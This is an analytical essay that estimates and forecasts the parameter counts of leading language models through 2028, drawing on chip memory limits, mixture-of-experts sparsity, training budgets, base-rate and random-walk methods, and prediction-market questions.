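Reasoning may sometimes also favour large models. Erdil expects larger models to gain more from extra computation per question, because a small one may become incoherent over a long text or miss complex patterns. Small models would then do best when the budget for each answer is tight, and large ones when customers are willing to pay for hours of work.

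### Sparse models store more without computing more

The budget formula and the cost of use depend on active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can add experts without changing how many the router picks for each token. This raises total parameters but hardly changes the computation per token.

| Open-weight model | Release | Total | Active | Total per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
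| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but only 1.3 times as many active parameters. A dense model as large as V4 Pro would need 33 times as much computation per token, in both training and use.

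But the ratio of total to active parameters seems to have stopped rising. It rose from about 4 in Mixtral to about 31 in Kimi K2, and has stayed near 30 in the largest models since. Moonshot AI roughly tripled both counts between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. If the ratio stays near 30, future growth in total parameters will make models more expensive to run, which was much less true of the growth from 2023 to 2025.

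Extra experts seem to help factual recall more than reasoning, as with the Switch models of 2021. All the experts also have to be held in memory, because different tokens need different ones. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over many servers, and during training it sent each token to experts on at most four servers to limit slow traffic between them.

### The memory of linked chips

Chips within one group, such as a server or a rack, exchange data much faster than chips in different groups. A model therefore runs most efficiently if all its parameters fit in the memory of a single group. The commentators who estimate that Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters start from this constraint.

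The group's memory also has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text of each request. As a rule of thumb, the commentators leave half of the memory for this cache and assume one byte per parameter, so a group with 14 terabytes suits a model of up to about 7 trillion parameters. In the table, the chip counts and memory sizes are specifications, the model sizes come from the rule of thumb, and the years are approximate.

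| Group of chips | Chips | Memory | In large numbers from | Largest model that fits well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 2023 | 0.3 trillion |
| NVIDIA H200 server | 8 | 1.1 TB | 2024 | 0.6 trillion |
| Google Trillium pod | 256 | 8 TB | Early 2025 | 4 trillion |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 64 | 6 TB | Late 2025 | 3 trillion |
| NVIDIA GB200 rack | 72 | 14 TB | 2026 | 7 trillion |
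| NVIDIA GB300 rack | 72 | 21 TB | 2026 | 10 trillion |
| Google Ironwood, 256-chip part | 256 | 49 TB | 2026 | 25 trillion |

Google can link up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in a pod, so its memory limit is far higher than 49 terabytes. But not every chip in a pod is directly linked to every other, so the practical limit is harder to work out than for an NVIDIA rack.

A rough calculation for the GB300 rack shows why half of the memory is a sensible share for the parameters. Suppose each request involves 500,000 tokens of text and has a 115-gigabyte cache. A 10-trillion-parameter model then leaves room for about 95 requests. To write one more token for each request, the chips read all the parameters once, or about 105 gigabytes per request, plus each request's own cache, for a total of 220 gigabytes per request.

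Halving the model to 5 trillion parameters lowers the total to about 150 gigabytes per request, a saving of only a third. With 18 trillion parameters, only 26 requests fit, and each accounts for about 810 gigabytes. That model is less than twice as large as the 10-trillion-parameter one but nearly four times as expensive to run. A company therefore has little reason to build a model that fills much less than half of the memory, and a strong reason not to build one that fills much more.

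#### Objections to the memory argument

The limit affects cost but doesn't rule out any size. DeepSeek-V3 is too large to run efficiently on one H100 server, yet DeepSeek sells it cheaply by spreading it over many servers. According to Musk, Grok-4 had 3 trillion parameters in 2025, when xAI still relied mostly on 8-chip servers. A company can also store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8, which doubles the size of the model that fits on a server.

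It is also hard to know which chips a company had in mind when it chose a model's size. The argument led to a guess that GPT-5 had 300 billion to 900 billion parameters, on the grounds that OpenAI still needed to run it on older servers. Critics replied that by August 2025 OpenAI probably had enough newer chips to reserve them for its best model. Li's test gives 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5, which fits the critics' view better, but only 570 billion for GPT-5.2, which does not.

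For Mythos, the commentators combine the memory limit with a guess about the training budget. They assume 10²⁷ operations, eight total parameters for each active one, and about 120 tokens per active parameter, because sparse models seem to need more text than dense ones. The budget formula then gives 1.2 trillion active parameters and roughly 10 trillion in total.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has since cast doubt on the budget. He wrote in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models, including models that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). With 10²⁶ operations and the other assumptions unchanged, the calculation gives 370 billion active parameters and 3 trillion in total, close to Li's 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5.

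McCandlish's disclosure weakens the case for 10 trillion parameters but doesn't rule it out. The word "most" allows for an exception, and a sparser model could still reach 10 trillion on the smaller budget of 10²⁶ operations. With 33 total parameters for each active one, the model would have about 300 billion active parameters, and the budget would be enough to train it on 55 trillion tokens.

### Why leading models shrank after GPT-4

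When OpenAI planned GPT-4, it had no product with hundreds of millions of users. After ChatGPT came out, demand soon exceeded what AI companies had expected. Erdil thinks this is when leading models began to shrink, because the cost of running them suddenly mattered as much as the cost of training them. Companies could shrink models through overtraining and distillation, and reasoning gave OpenAI another motive to do so in 2024.

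Memory limits probably also favoured smaller models. At one byte per parameter, GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters fill the memory of almost three H100 servers, before counting the memory needed to handle requests. A model with 200 billion to 390 billion parameters, the likely range for GPT-4o, fits on one server, though at the upper end it leaves less than half of the memory free for requests.

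The move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, which Erdil also lists, explains at most part of the drop in size from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. According to the leaks, GPT-4 had about 280 billion active parameters, made up of about 55 billion that every token uses and the two experts chosen for each token. For a training budget of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the best size is 410 billion parameters for a dense model. For a sparse model it is about 170 billion active parameters, if each needs 120 training tokens, as the commentators assume. GPT-4 was therefore at most about 1.7 times too large for its budget, whereas GPT-4o is probably less than a quarter of GPT-4's size. Chinchilla's rule matters more for the years before GPT-4, when it ended the race towards ever larger dense models.

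A shortage of chips then prolonged the period of smaller models at OpenAI. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run needed at least 200,000 chips and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while users and researchers also needed them.

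OpenAI also had cheaper ways to improve its models, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Both limits were temporary in You's view, but he thought that even making runs 100 times larger every three years would be ambitious, since computing capacity would have to grow fivefold each year.

### Why they grew again in 2025 and 2026

If memory was an important limit, companies with larger groups of chips should have built larger models first. The timing fits this fairly well. Google had its 8-terabyte Trillium pods by early 2025, and Li's estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that March, is 3.0 trillion parameters. OpenAI had to wait until 2026 for enough NVIDIA racks, and the estimates for its models rise from 570 billion parameters for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GPT-5 is again the exception, and the estimates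 are rough, so the timing supports the memory argument but doesn't test it.

GPT-4.5 was a very large model released before there was hardware suited to it, so OpenAI could run it only slowly and expensively on the servers of early 2025. Reinforcement learning would have been slow for the same reason, which may be why OpenAI never released a reasoning version. This is an inference, but it would explain why the largest model of early 2025 was worse than smaller ones that could reason.

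Small models have also lost the brief advantage they had when reasoning was new. In mid-2024, for example, Anthropic's best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the middle of its range. In late 2026 it is Claude Fable 5.2, which IT之家 ranks above Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 in pretraining scale.

#### What OpenAI's loss record adds

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own computer code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that first produced major mathematical results. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the mathematical model gave it 47%.

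In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation organisation METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work. It does not mention model size. OpenAI may have used the added computation to train larger models, but it could also have used it to train on more text or to improve the data, so the record does not show how much its models grew.

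Zvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. So the base models behind OpenAI's main products improved little for almost three years, and nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining. This is consistent with OpenAI keeping its main models fairly small, but doesn't prove it, since a smaller model trained with better methods can have the same loss as a larger, older one.

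Some of the change in 2026 may be an artefact, a possibility that Toby Ord raised and Zvi thinks unlikely. The test set is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token, but that change came too early to explain a break in 2026.

In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the break. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A base model code-named Spud was ready around March 2026, close to the break in METR's plot, and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra came perhaps five or six months later. Since the largest training runs usually last three to four months, OpenAI had enough time to scale up further on chips it already had. If gw is right, part of the fast pace in 2026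 is catching up and won't repeat. OpenAI's own explanation is compatible with gw's.

### One-time shifts and continuing pressures

| Force | Effect on the leader's size | Likely to continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | Smaller | No |
| Jump in demand after ChatGPT | Smaller | The cost remains, but another such jump is unlikely |
| First use of reasoning | Smaller | No, though longer reasoning still rewards cheap tokens |
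| Distillation and synthetic data | Smaller | Yes, but they also improve large models |
| Growing training budgets | Larger | Yes |
| Rising share of inactive parameters | Larger | Uncertain, since the ratio has stayed near 30 |
| More memory per group of chips | Larger | Yes, in steps as new systems arrive |
| OpenAI's backlog of pretraining research | Unclear | No |

Erdil likewise treats the change of rule as a one-time effect and expects demand to grow more slowly than it did after GPT-4. He thinks better hardware will favour larger models, even with reasoning and synthetic data. The cost of running a model still limits its size, but perhaps less than in 2024. Outside estimates put Anthropic's gross margin on API sales above 80% in mid-2026. If they are right, the company could afford to run a considerably larger model at the same price, provided it had enough chips.

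The small sizes of 2024 therefore came from an unusual combination of a recent jump in demand, little memory in most servers, and reasoning so new that companies could gain more from it than from a larger network. The years 2020 and 2021 are also poor guides to the next two years, because developers then used a rule that made dense models too large. Conditions in 2025 and 2026 are the most similar, but those two years provide only two year-end leaders per ranking.

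A new technique could still favour small models for a while, as reasoning did, and so could a shortage of chips or an agreement between companies. OpenAI has proposed that developers set common limits on pretraining loss and stay within them until they can monitor their models better. Companies would then have less to gain from larger models, and Kaplan warns that they might rely more on reinforcement learning instead. GPT-4.5 would have reached such a limit before o3, although o3 was more capable.

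## What the record implies for the leaders of 2027 and 2028

The leader at the end of 2027 will most likely have between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. The chance that it has fewer than 100 billion is about 2%, although a simple count of past leaders gives 11%. The difference comes from how much weight a forecaster gives to the size of the current leader.

### Laplace's rule of succession

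None of the seven benchmark leaders from 2020 to 2026 was small, but a forecast of exactly zero would be too confident. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. None of the seven yearly leaders since 2020 was small, so the rule puts the chance that the next one will be small at (0 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 1/9, or about 11%.

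The formula is exact if every year has the same unknown chance of a small leader, the years are independent, and a forecaster without data would consider every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. This last assumption, the forecaster's prior, implies even odds of a small leader before any data, which is generous to small models.

The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds only half a success and half a failure. The table shows how the answer depends on the prior and the first year counted.

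| First year counted | Small leaders | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 of 9 | 27% | 25% |
| 2020 | 0 of 7 | 11% | 6% |
| 2023 | 0 of 4 | 17% | 10% |
| 2025 | 0 of 2 | 25% | 17% |

Starting in 2023 instead of 2020 raises the estimate because it removes three years in which a large model won. Since no small model has won in the record, the estimate depends only on the prior and the number of years counted. A sceptic who began with the equivalent of one small-model win in 20 trials would now estimate the chance at 1/27, or about 4%.

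The rule also works with the weighted counts from earlier, because its result is linear in s. Based on the benchmark leaders since 2020, it gives a 44% chance that the 2027 leader will have fewer than 500 billion parameters, a 64% chance of fewer than 1 trillion and an 88% chance of fewer than 10 trillion. The forecast for 2028 is the same until the 2027 result is known.

The 64% is hard to believe, since all three current leaders probably have more than 1 trillion parameters. Laplace's rule gives GPT-3's win in 2020 as much weight as Claude Fable 5.2's in 2026.

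### Persistence from one year to the next

A new leader is usually fairly close in size to the old one. The table uses the central size estimates for the benchmark leaders and assumes that o1 is as large as GPT-4o and Fable 5.2 is as large as Fable 5. The last column gives the change in the base-10 logarithm of size, which the next method uses.

| Change of leader | Size multiplied by | Change in log10 |
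|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Gopher | 1.6 | +0.20 |
| Gopher to PaLM | 1.9 | +0.29 |
| PaLM to GPT-4 | 3.3 | +0.52 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 0.22 | −0.66 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 to Fable 5.2 | 6.1 | +0.79 |

The largest fall in parameter count was by a factor of 4.6. A fall from 3.5 trillion parameters to below 100 billion would be by a factor of more than 35.

Since 2020, six years have begun with a leading model above 100 billion parameters, and none of those years ended with a leader below that size. By this count, Laplace's rule gives a 1/8 chance, or 13%, that the lead will pass to a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters in 2027.

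Only 2024 began with a leader above 1 trillion parameters, so the estimate has to count crossings of that line in both directions. Three of the eight changes of leader since 2018 crossed it, which gives a (3 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 40% chance that the next change will too. Fable 5.2 has about a 90% chance of being above 1 trillion, so the chance that the next leader is below it is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%. The same method gives a 21% to 40% chance of a leader below 500 billion, depending on which side of that line o1 and GPT-5.2 are, and an 84% chance of one below 10 trillion.

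These figures account only roughly for the current leader's size. A leader with 1.1 trillion parameters and one with 9 trillion would produce the same forecast, although the first is far more likely to have a successor below 1 trillion.

### A random walk in size

A random walk uses the distance as well. It assumes that the logarithm of the leader's size changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a random amount whose typical size is the spread. The chance that the next leader is below a threshold T is

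P(below T) = Φ((log10 T − log10 S − drift) / spread),

where S is the current leader's size and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that is less than x standard deviations above its centre.

Suppose the current leader has 4 trillion parameters, the drift is zero and the spread is 0.5, which means a typical change is a factor of about 3. One trillion parameters is then 0.60 below the starting point on the log scale, or 1.2 standard deviations, and the chance of ending below it is 11%. 100 billion is 3.2 standard deviations below the starting point, and the chance of ending below that is under 0.1%.

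The six changes in the table average 0.22, equivalent to the 65% yearly growth found earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The current size is also uncertain, and Li's interval for Fable 5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.31. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation for 2027 is √(0.49² + 0.31²) = 0.58. For 2028, which includes two yearly changes, it is 0.76.

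For a leader below 1 trillion parameters in 2027, with sizes in billions, the calculation is

Φ((3 − 3.54 − 0.22) / 0.58) = Φ(−1.31) = 9%.

| Total parameters | 2027 | 2028 | 2027, no drift | 2028, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Below 500 billion | 3% | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| Below 1 trillion | 9% | 10% | 17% | 24% |
| Below 10 trillion | 66% | 51% | 78% | 73% |

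The middle forecast is 5.8 trillion parameters for 2027 and 9.5 trillion for 2028. The columns without drift matter because six changes are too few to establish a trend. The drift of 0.22 has a standard error of 0.20, so the record is almost compatible with no growth.

The spread is not very sensitive to disputed entries. If o1 has 1.3 trillion parameters instead of 390 billion, the spread falls from 0.49 to 0.42. Some of the spread comes from errors in the size estimates, so the true yearly changes may be smaller.

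This calculation isn't possible for the Arena leaders because nobody has a good size estimate for Gemini-Exp-1206 or Gemini 4 Carbon. If Carbon has 3.0 trillion parameters, the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the drift and spread are the same, the chance of a leader below 1 trillion in 2027 is 12% instead of 9%. The uncertainty about Carbon's size is larger than this example suggests.

### Why the methods disagree about small models

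Laplace's rule gives an 11% chance that the leader of 2027 will be small, and the random walk gives 0.1%. The 11% figure is too high because the rule only counts years and doesn't account for how far the present leader is above 100 billion parameters. When GPT-3 led with 175 billion, a model less than 50% smaller could have been below 100 billion.

The second figure is too low because it depends on the extreme tail of a bell curve fitted to six numbers. The standard correction when the spread is estimated from so few cases is to use Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. With five degrees of freedom, it raises the chance from 0.1% to 1.4% for 2027 and from 0.5% to 2.4% for 2028. The relative change is much smaller near the centre, where the chance of a leader below 1 trillion in 2027 rises from 9% to 12%.

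Even a forecast with fat tails is based on the assumption that future changes will have the same kinds of causes as past ones. A new design might break that assumption. For example, a network that runs the same layers several times can do more computation without more parameters. A developer might also try a new training method on a small model first, as OpenAI may have done with o1-mini. But to count as the year's best, that model would have to be ahead on 31 December, before anyone had applied the method to a larger one. Small models have led so briefly since 2020 that it would be hard to justify giving this outcome a high probability.

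The rankings could also change in ways that would help small models. A publisher might add tests that let models search for facts instead of recalling them, or start to subtract points for cost. However, a ranking that included cost would no longer identify the best model in the usual sense.

Half a percentage point a year seems enough to allow for changes in the rankings, with another point in 2028 for a new design. Adding these allowances to the fat-tailed figures gives about 2% for 2027 and 4% for 2028.

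| Total parameters | Laplace, since 2020 | Persistence | Random walk, 2027 | Estimate for 2027 | Estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 billion | 11% | 13% | 0.1% | 2% | 4% |
| Below 500 billion | 44% | 21% to 40% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Below 1 trillion | 64% | 42% | 9% | 15% | 17% |
| Below 10 trillion | 88% | 84% | 66% | 70% | 50% |

The last two columns are judgements. They are close to the random walk's estimates, between the versions with and without drift, and somewhat higher at the two lowest thresholds because of the fat tails. The estimate for 10 trillion in 2028 allows more for growth, because the groups of chips arriving in 2026 and 2027 remove much of the cost of running larger models. The chance of fewer than 1 trillion parameters should be perhaps five percentage points higher for Arena's leader alone, because so little is known about Carbon.

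### Models already in training

Elon Musk's announcements about Grok 5 show how large the next models may be and how unreliable such plans are. The 6-trillion-parameter model was originally due at the end of 2025, according to R&D World. Musk then planned to release it in early 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported his promise that it would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin. On 10 November 2026, he said it should overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within another two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

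The models xAI released in the meantime were smaller than the 3-trillion-parameter Grok-4, starting with Grok 4.20 at 0.5 trillion. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that the company had finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model, about three times the size of the one then in use. Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A researcher estimated that it had about 1.5 trillion parameters, and Musk replied that a 2-trillion-parameter model would finish the first stage of training within a week, according to iXBT's *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026).

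So xAI's main model shrank to a sixth of its size and then tripled within about a year. The fall is larger than any between two year-end leaders in the record, which supports using a wide spread. It also makes a company's announcement of a 6-trillion-parameter model weak evidence about what it will be selling a year later.

Other companies' plans are known mainly from rumours. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* says ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is developing a model with several trillion parameters. The article wrongly attributes Claude Mythos to OpenAI, so its details deserve little trust.

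Traders on Kalshi have been unsure who will lead at the end of 2026. An undated set of odds on Solflare gives Anthropic 51%, Google 26% and OpenAI 15%. The size of the leading model depends little on which of these companies leads, because the best current models of all three probably have more than 1 trillion parameters. No announced or rumoured candidate for 2027 is anywhere near as small as 100 billion parameters.

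### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Because the models' sizes remain secret, the scores below are averages over both outcomes, weighted by how likely each now seems.

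#### Erdil's forecasts of December 2024

Erdil forecast that the trend towards smaller models would reverse. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

Whether he was right depends on which models count. A reasonable list is GPT-4.5, Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, though GPT-5 came out only in August. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were almost certainly larger than GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters. By Li's estimates, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of the other three was too, which would make a majority of the five.

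However, the two examples Erdil named were GPT-5 and Claude 4. Li estimates 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5 and 847 billion for Claude Opus 4.1, which should be the same size as Opus 4. If "most" of two models means both, the chance that the forecast came true is only about 8%. But Li's test gives just 620 billion for GPT-4, so both newer models are larger than GPT-4 when measured the same way.

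Erdil also gave a 60% chance that model sizes would grow by less than a factor of 10 in the three years after the new generation arrived. That forecast will fail if models reach 30 trillion parameters by early 2028, counting from Grok-3, or 20 trillion by August 2028, counting from GPT-5. Under the random walk, the leader has a 70% to 90% chance of being below those sizes. The largest model may be larger than the leader, so the chance that the forecast holds is somewhat lower, but it still looks at least as likely as Erdil thought.

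#### Manifold's markets

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money. Probably in late 2024, its traders gave a 9% chance that the best language model of 2025 would have fewer than 500 billion parameters. The figure appears among the related questions on Manifold's *How many parameters will the cutting edge foundation model have in 2030?*

The traders' 9% was a bold forecast, because two of the four benchmark leaders from 2020 to 2023 had fewer than 500 billion parameters, and Laplace's rule would have given 50%. By Arena's ranking, the traders were probably right, because Gemini 3 Pro led at the end of 2025. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts that model at multiple trillions of parameters, which fits Li's estimate for its predecessor. By the benchmark rankings, the leader was GPT-5.2, which has about a 40% chance of being below 500 billion, so 9% looks too low.

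The traders were less consistent about GPT-5. Before its release, they gave an 87% chance that it would have more than 1 trillion parameters (Manifold, *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?*), close to the 84% that Li's estimate implies. They also gave a 15% chance that it would have more than 100 trillion (Manifold, *Will GPT-5 have over 100 trillion parameters?*). A total of 100 trillion parameters is 50 times Li's estimate and was never plausible, since a model that large would have filled the memory of about 90 of the H200 servers of the time.

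| Forecast | Stated chance | Chance it was true, on present evidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most next-generation models larger than GPT-4 (five models) | 80% | 91% | 0.09 |
| The same, counting only GPT-5 and Claude 4 | 80% | 8% | 0.59 |
| Best model of 2025 below 500 billion (Arena) | 9% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Best model of 2025 below 500 billion (benchmarks) | 9% | 40% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 above 1 trillion | 87% | 84% | 0.14 |
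| GPT-5 smaller than GPT-4 | 28% | 44% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 above 100 trillion | 15% | Near 0% | 0.02 |

Two of these forecasts go from good to bad when the definition changes. The first depends more on which models are chosen than on any remaining doubt about their sizes.

### Why questions about size may never resolve

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so none of the three markets on it has a clear answer. The rules for the 1-trillion question require confirmation from OpenAI, Microsoft or their current or former staff, directly or through a journalist. Without that confirmation, the market stays open until 2030.

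Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?* has further problems. It defines GPT-5 as the next big successor to GPT-4, whatever its name. When GPT-4.5 came out, a trader asked whether it counted, but nobody could say because the person who wrote the rules had deleted their account. Another trader asked whether the market would ever resolve and was told it might if details leaked.

The odds are also less informative when a market's resolution is slow or doubtful. A trader who thinks a 15% chance of a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-5 is absurdly high gains little by betting against it, because the stake may be tied up for years. Only 14 people had traded in that market.

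Some question writers set a default answer. Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters*, for example, resolves to "No" if nobody can establish a system's parameter count. This guarantees an answer, but the odds then also depend on whether the size becomes known. Suppose the leader of 2027 has a 15% chance of being below 1 trillion parameters, and developers disclose the size in one case out of five. With a "No" default, the correct price for a question on whether the leader is below 1 trillion would be 3%, which a reader could mistake for near-certainty that the leader is very large.

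The ranking half of the question is much easier. Good Judgment Open's question on Arena's leader for 13 November 2026 specifies the page, column, time of day and two tie-breaks. Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* relies on Kalshi's rules. In December 2025 its traders gave Google an 82% chance, and Google led.

A question about size can borrow that half and add a fixed procedure for the rest:

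> At noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2027, will the language model with the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard, at default settings, have fewer than 1 trillion total parameters? If models tie for the highest score, the one released earliest counts. The total includes the parameters of inactive experts. If the developer publishes a total by 30 June 2028, that figure will be used. Otherwise, the central estimate from a named test will be used, based on the version of the test published before this question opened. If neither figure exists, the question is void.

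The version matters because Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 halved when he revised his paper. Even with this wording, if the developer doesn't disclose the model's size, traders are betting on a test result that may differ from the true size. The question's text should therefore make this clear, and forecasters should account for the test's known errors in their estimates.

Another option is to ask only about models whose size is public. For example, the question "Will any open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters be in Arena's top ten on 31 December 2027?" would resolve the same day. It would also give some warning of a small leader, since a small model could hardly take first place without other small models getting close.

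Questions about fixed test scores are also easy to resolve, but they don't measure whether a small model is the best one. Manifold's *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence* gives a 25% chance that a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters will reach set scores on three tests of science, programming and mathematics before 2027. A small model could reach all three and still be far behind the best model, because large models reached those scores earlier.

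### Will the leader have hundreds of trillions of parameters?

The highest detailed forecast is *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov, in which the largest models grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031.

Nesov starts from a target speed that users will accept, 80 tokens a second. A common shortcut lets a model produce about three tokens in each pass through the network, so one pass, in which the chips read the parameters from memory, can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. Chips in a GB300 rack take 36 milliseconds to read all of their memory, and NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips take 13.

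If parameters fill half the memory, a chain of N racks needs about (N + 1) / 2 full reads per pass. A model on GB300 therefore has to fit on one rack, while a model on Rubin can spread over four. At 4 bits per parameter, the limits are 20 trillion parameters in 2026 and 83 trillion in 2027. The limit for the Rubin Ultra racks expected in 2028 is above 400 trillion.

At that point the training budget becomes the tighter limit. Nesov assumes the budget grows 15-fold, from 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, and the ratio of total to active parameters rises from 8 to 30. A model that sparse would ideally train on 240 tokens per active parameter. The budget formula then gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 110 trillion in total.

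The forecast is twice as high because Nesov expects developers to run short of text. They would then use the remaining computation to train a larger model, with 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total. The assumed shortage therefore accounts for more than half of the predicted size.

The starting point is also uncertain, because McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations. If a budget of 10²⁶ grows 15-fold by 2028, the same formula gives about 1 trillion active parameters and 31 trillion total parameters, and there would be enough text for training. The forecast therefore changes by a factor of almost eight if the typical Claude model is the right base.

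One reader of the post objected that newer research supports training on more text per parameter as budgets grow, which would make the best model smaller. Nesov replied that those results come from experiments with small budgets and that repeating text can supply part of what is needed. Another reader cited a report that NVIDIA's larger racks are late, which could delay the hardware that the 2028 model needs.

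Forecasters on Metaculus expected even larger models. In late 2024, 50 of them gave a median of 2.1 quadrillion parameters for the largest machine learning model trained before 2030, in *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model*. To reach that from Grok-4's 3 trillion, the largest model would have to grow almost ninefold every year from the end of 2026. The question covers all machine learning models, though, including some systems that store huge tables of numbers.

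The leader is often smaller than the largest known model, so none of these figures is a forecast for it. To reach 240 trillion at the end of 2028, the leader would have to grow more than eightfold two years in a row, and it hasn't grown that fast in any year since 2020. The random walk gives about a 3% chance of this and about a 9% chance of more than 100 trillion. Nesov's hardware argument is a reason to raise these chances somewhat, but it mainly supports a leader in the tens of trillions.

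#### Erdil's case for 1 to 10 trillion

Erdil thinks that customers' budgets will keep models smaller. In December 2024 he estimated that chips available then could run a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million output tokens. That would be close to what it costs to hire a person for the task. A customer could do better by giving a model with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters more time to reason. He called this speculation and advised against putting much weight on it.

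In a reply to a comment, Nesov put the price of the 240-trillion-parameter model at about $165 per million output tokens, one eighteenth of Erdil's figure for a model less than half as large. Erdil's model, a 50-fold enlargement of GPT-4, would use about 14 trillion parameters per token by the leaked figures, compared with 7.9 trillion for Nesov's, which explains part of the gap. Most of the rest must come from hardware. Erdil had to spread the model over dozens of small servers, while Nesov assumes a few racks with far more memory. If Nesov's price is roughly right, Erdil's argument fails for 2028, although it was reasonable for the chips of 2024.

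Cost also affects rankings less than it affects sales. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its highest effort level, which few customers need for ordinary work. A company can offer a very expensive model mainly to hold first place, as long as the public can buy access to it. Erdil could therefore be right about which models people use most even if he is wrong about which one ranks first.

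#### What Karpathy and Altman predicted

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of what he calls a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing it as a model with a few billion parameters that gives up most of its encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for ability. It would reason well, recognise when it didn't know a fact, and look it up.

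Gawronsky, in *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, quotes Karpathy as saying that a billion-parameter model might hold a productive conversation in 20 years. Karpathy was predicting that such a model would be useful, not that it would rank first, and his date is far beyond 2028. In a passage quoted by Willison, he also argues that models must get larger before they can get smaller. He says developers need large models to rewrite the training data into a form from which small ones can learn to think without memorising so much.

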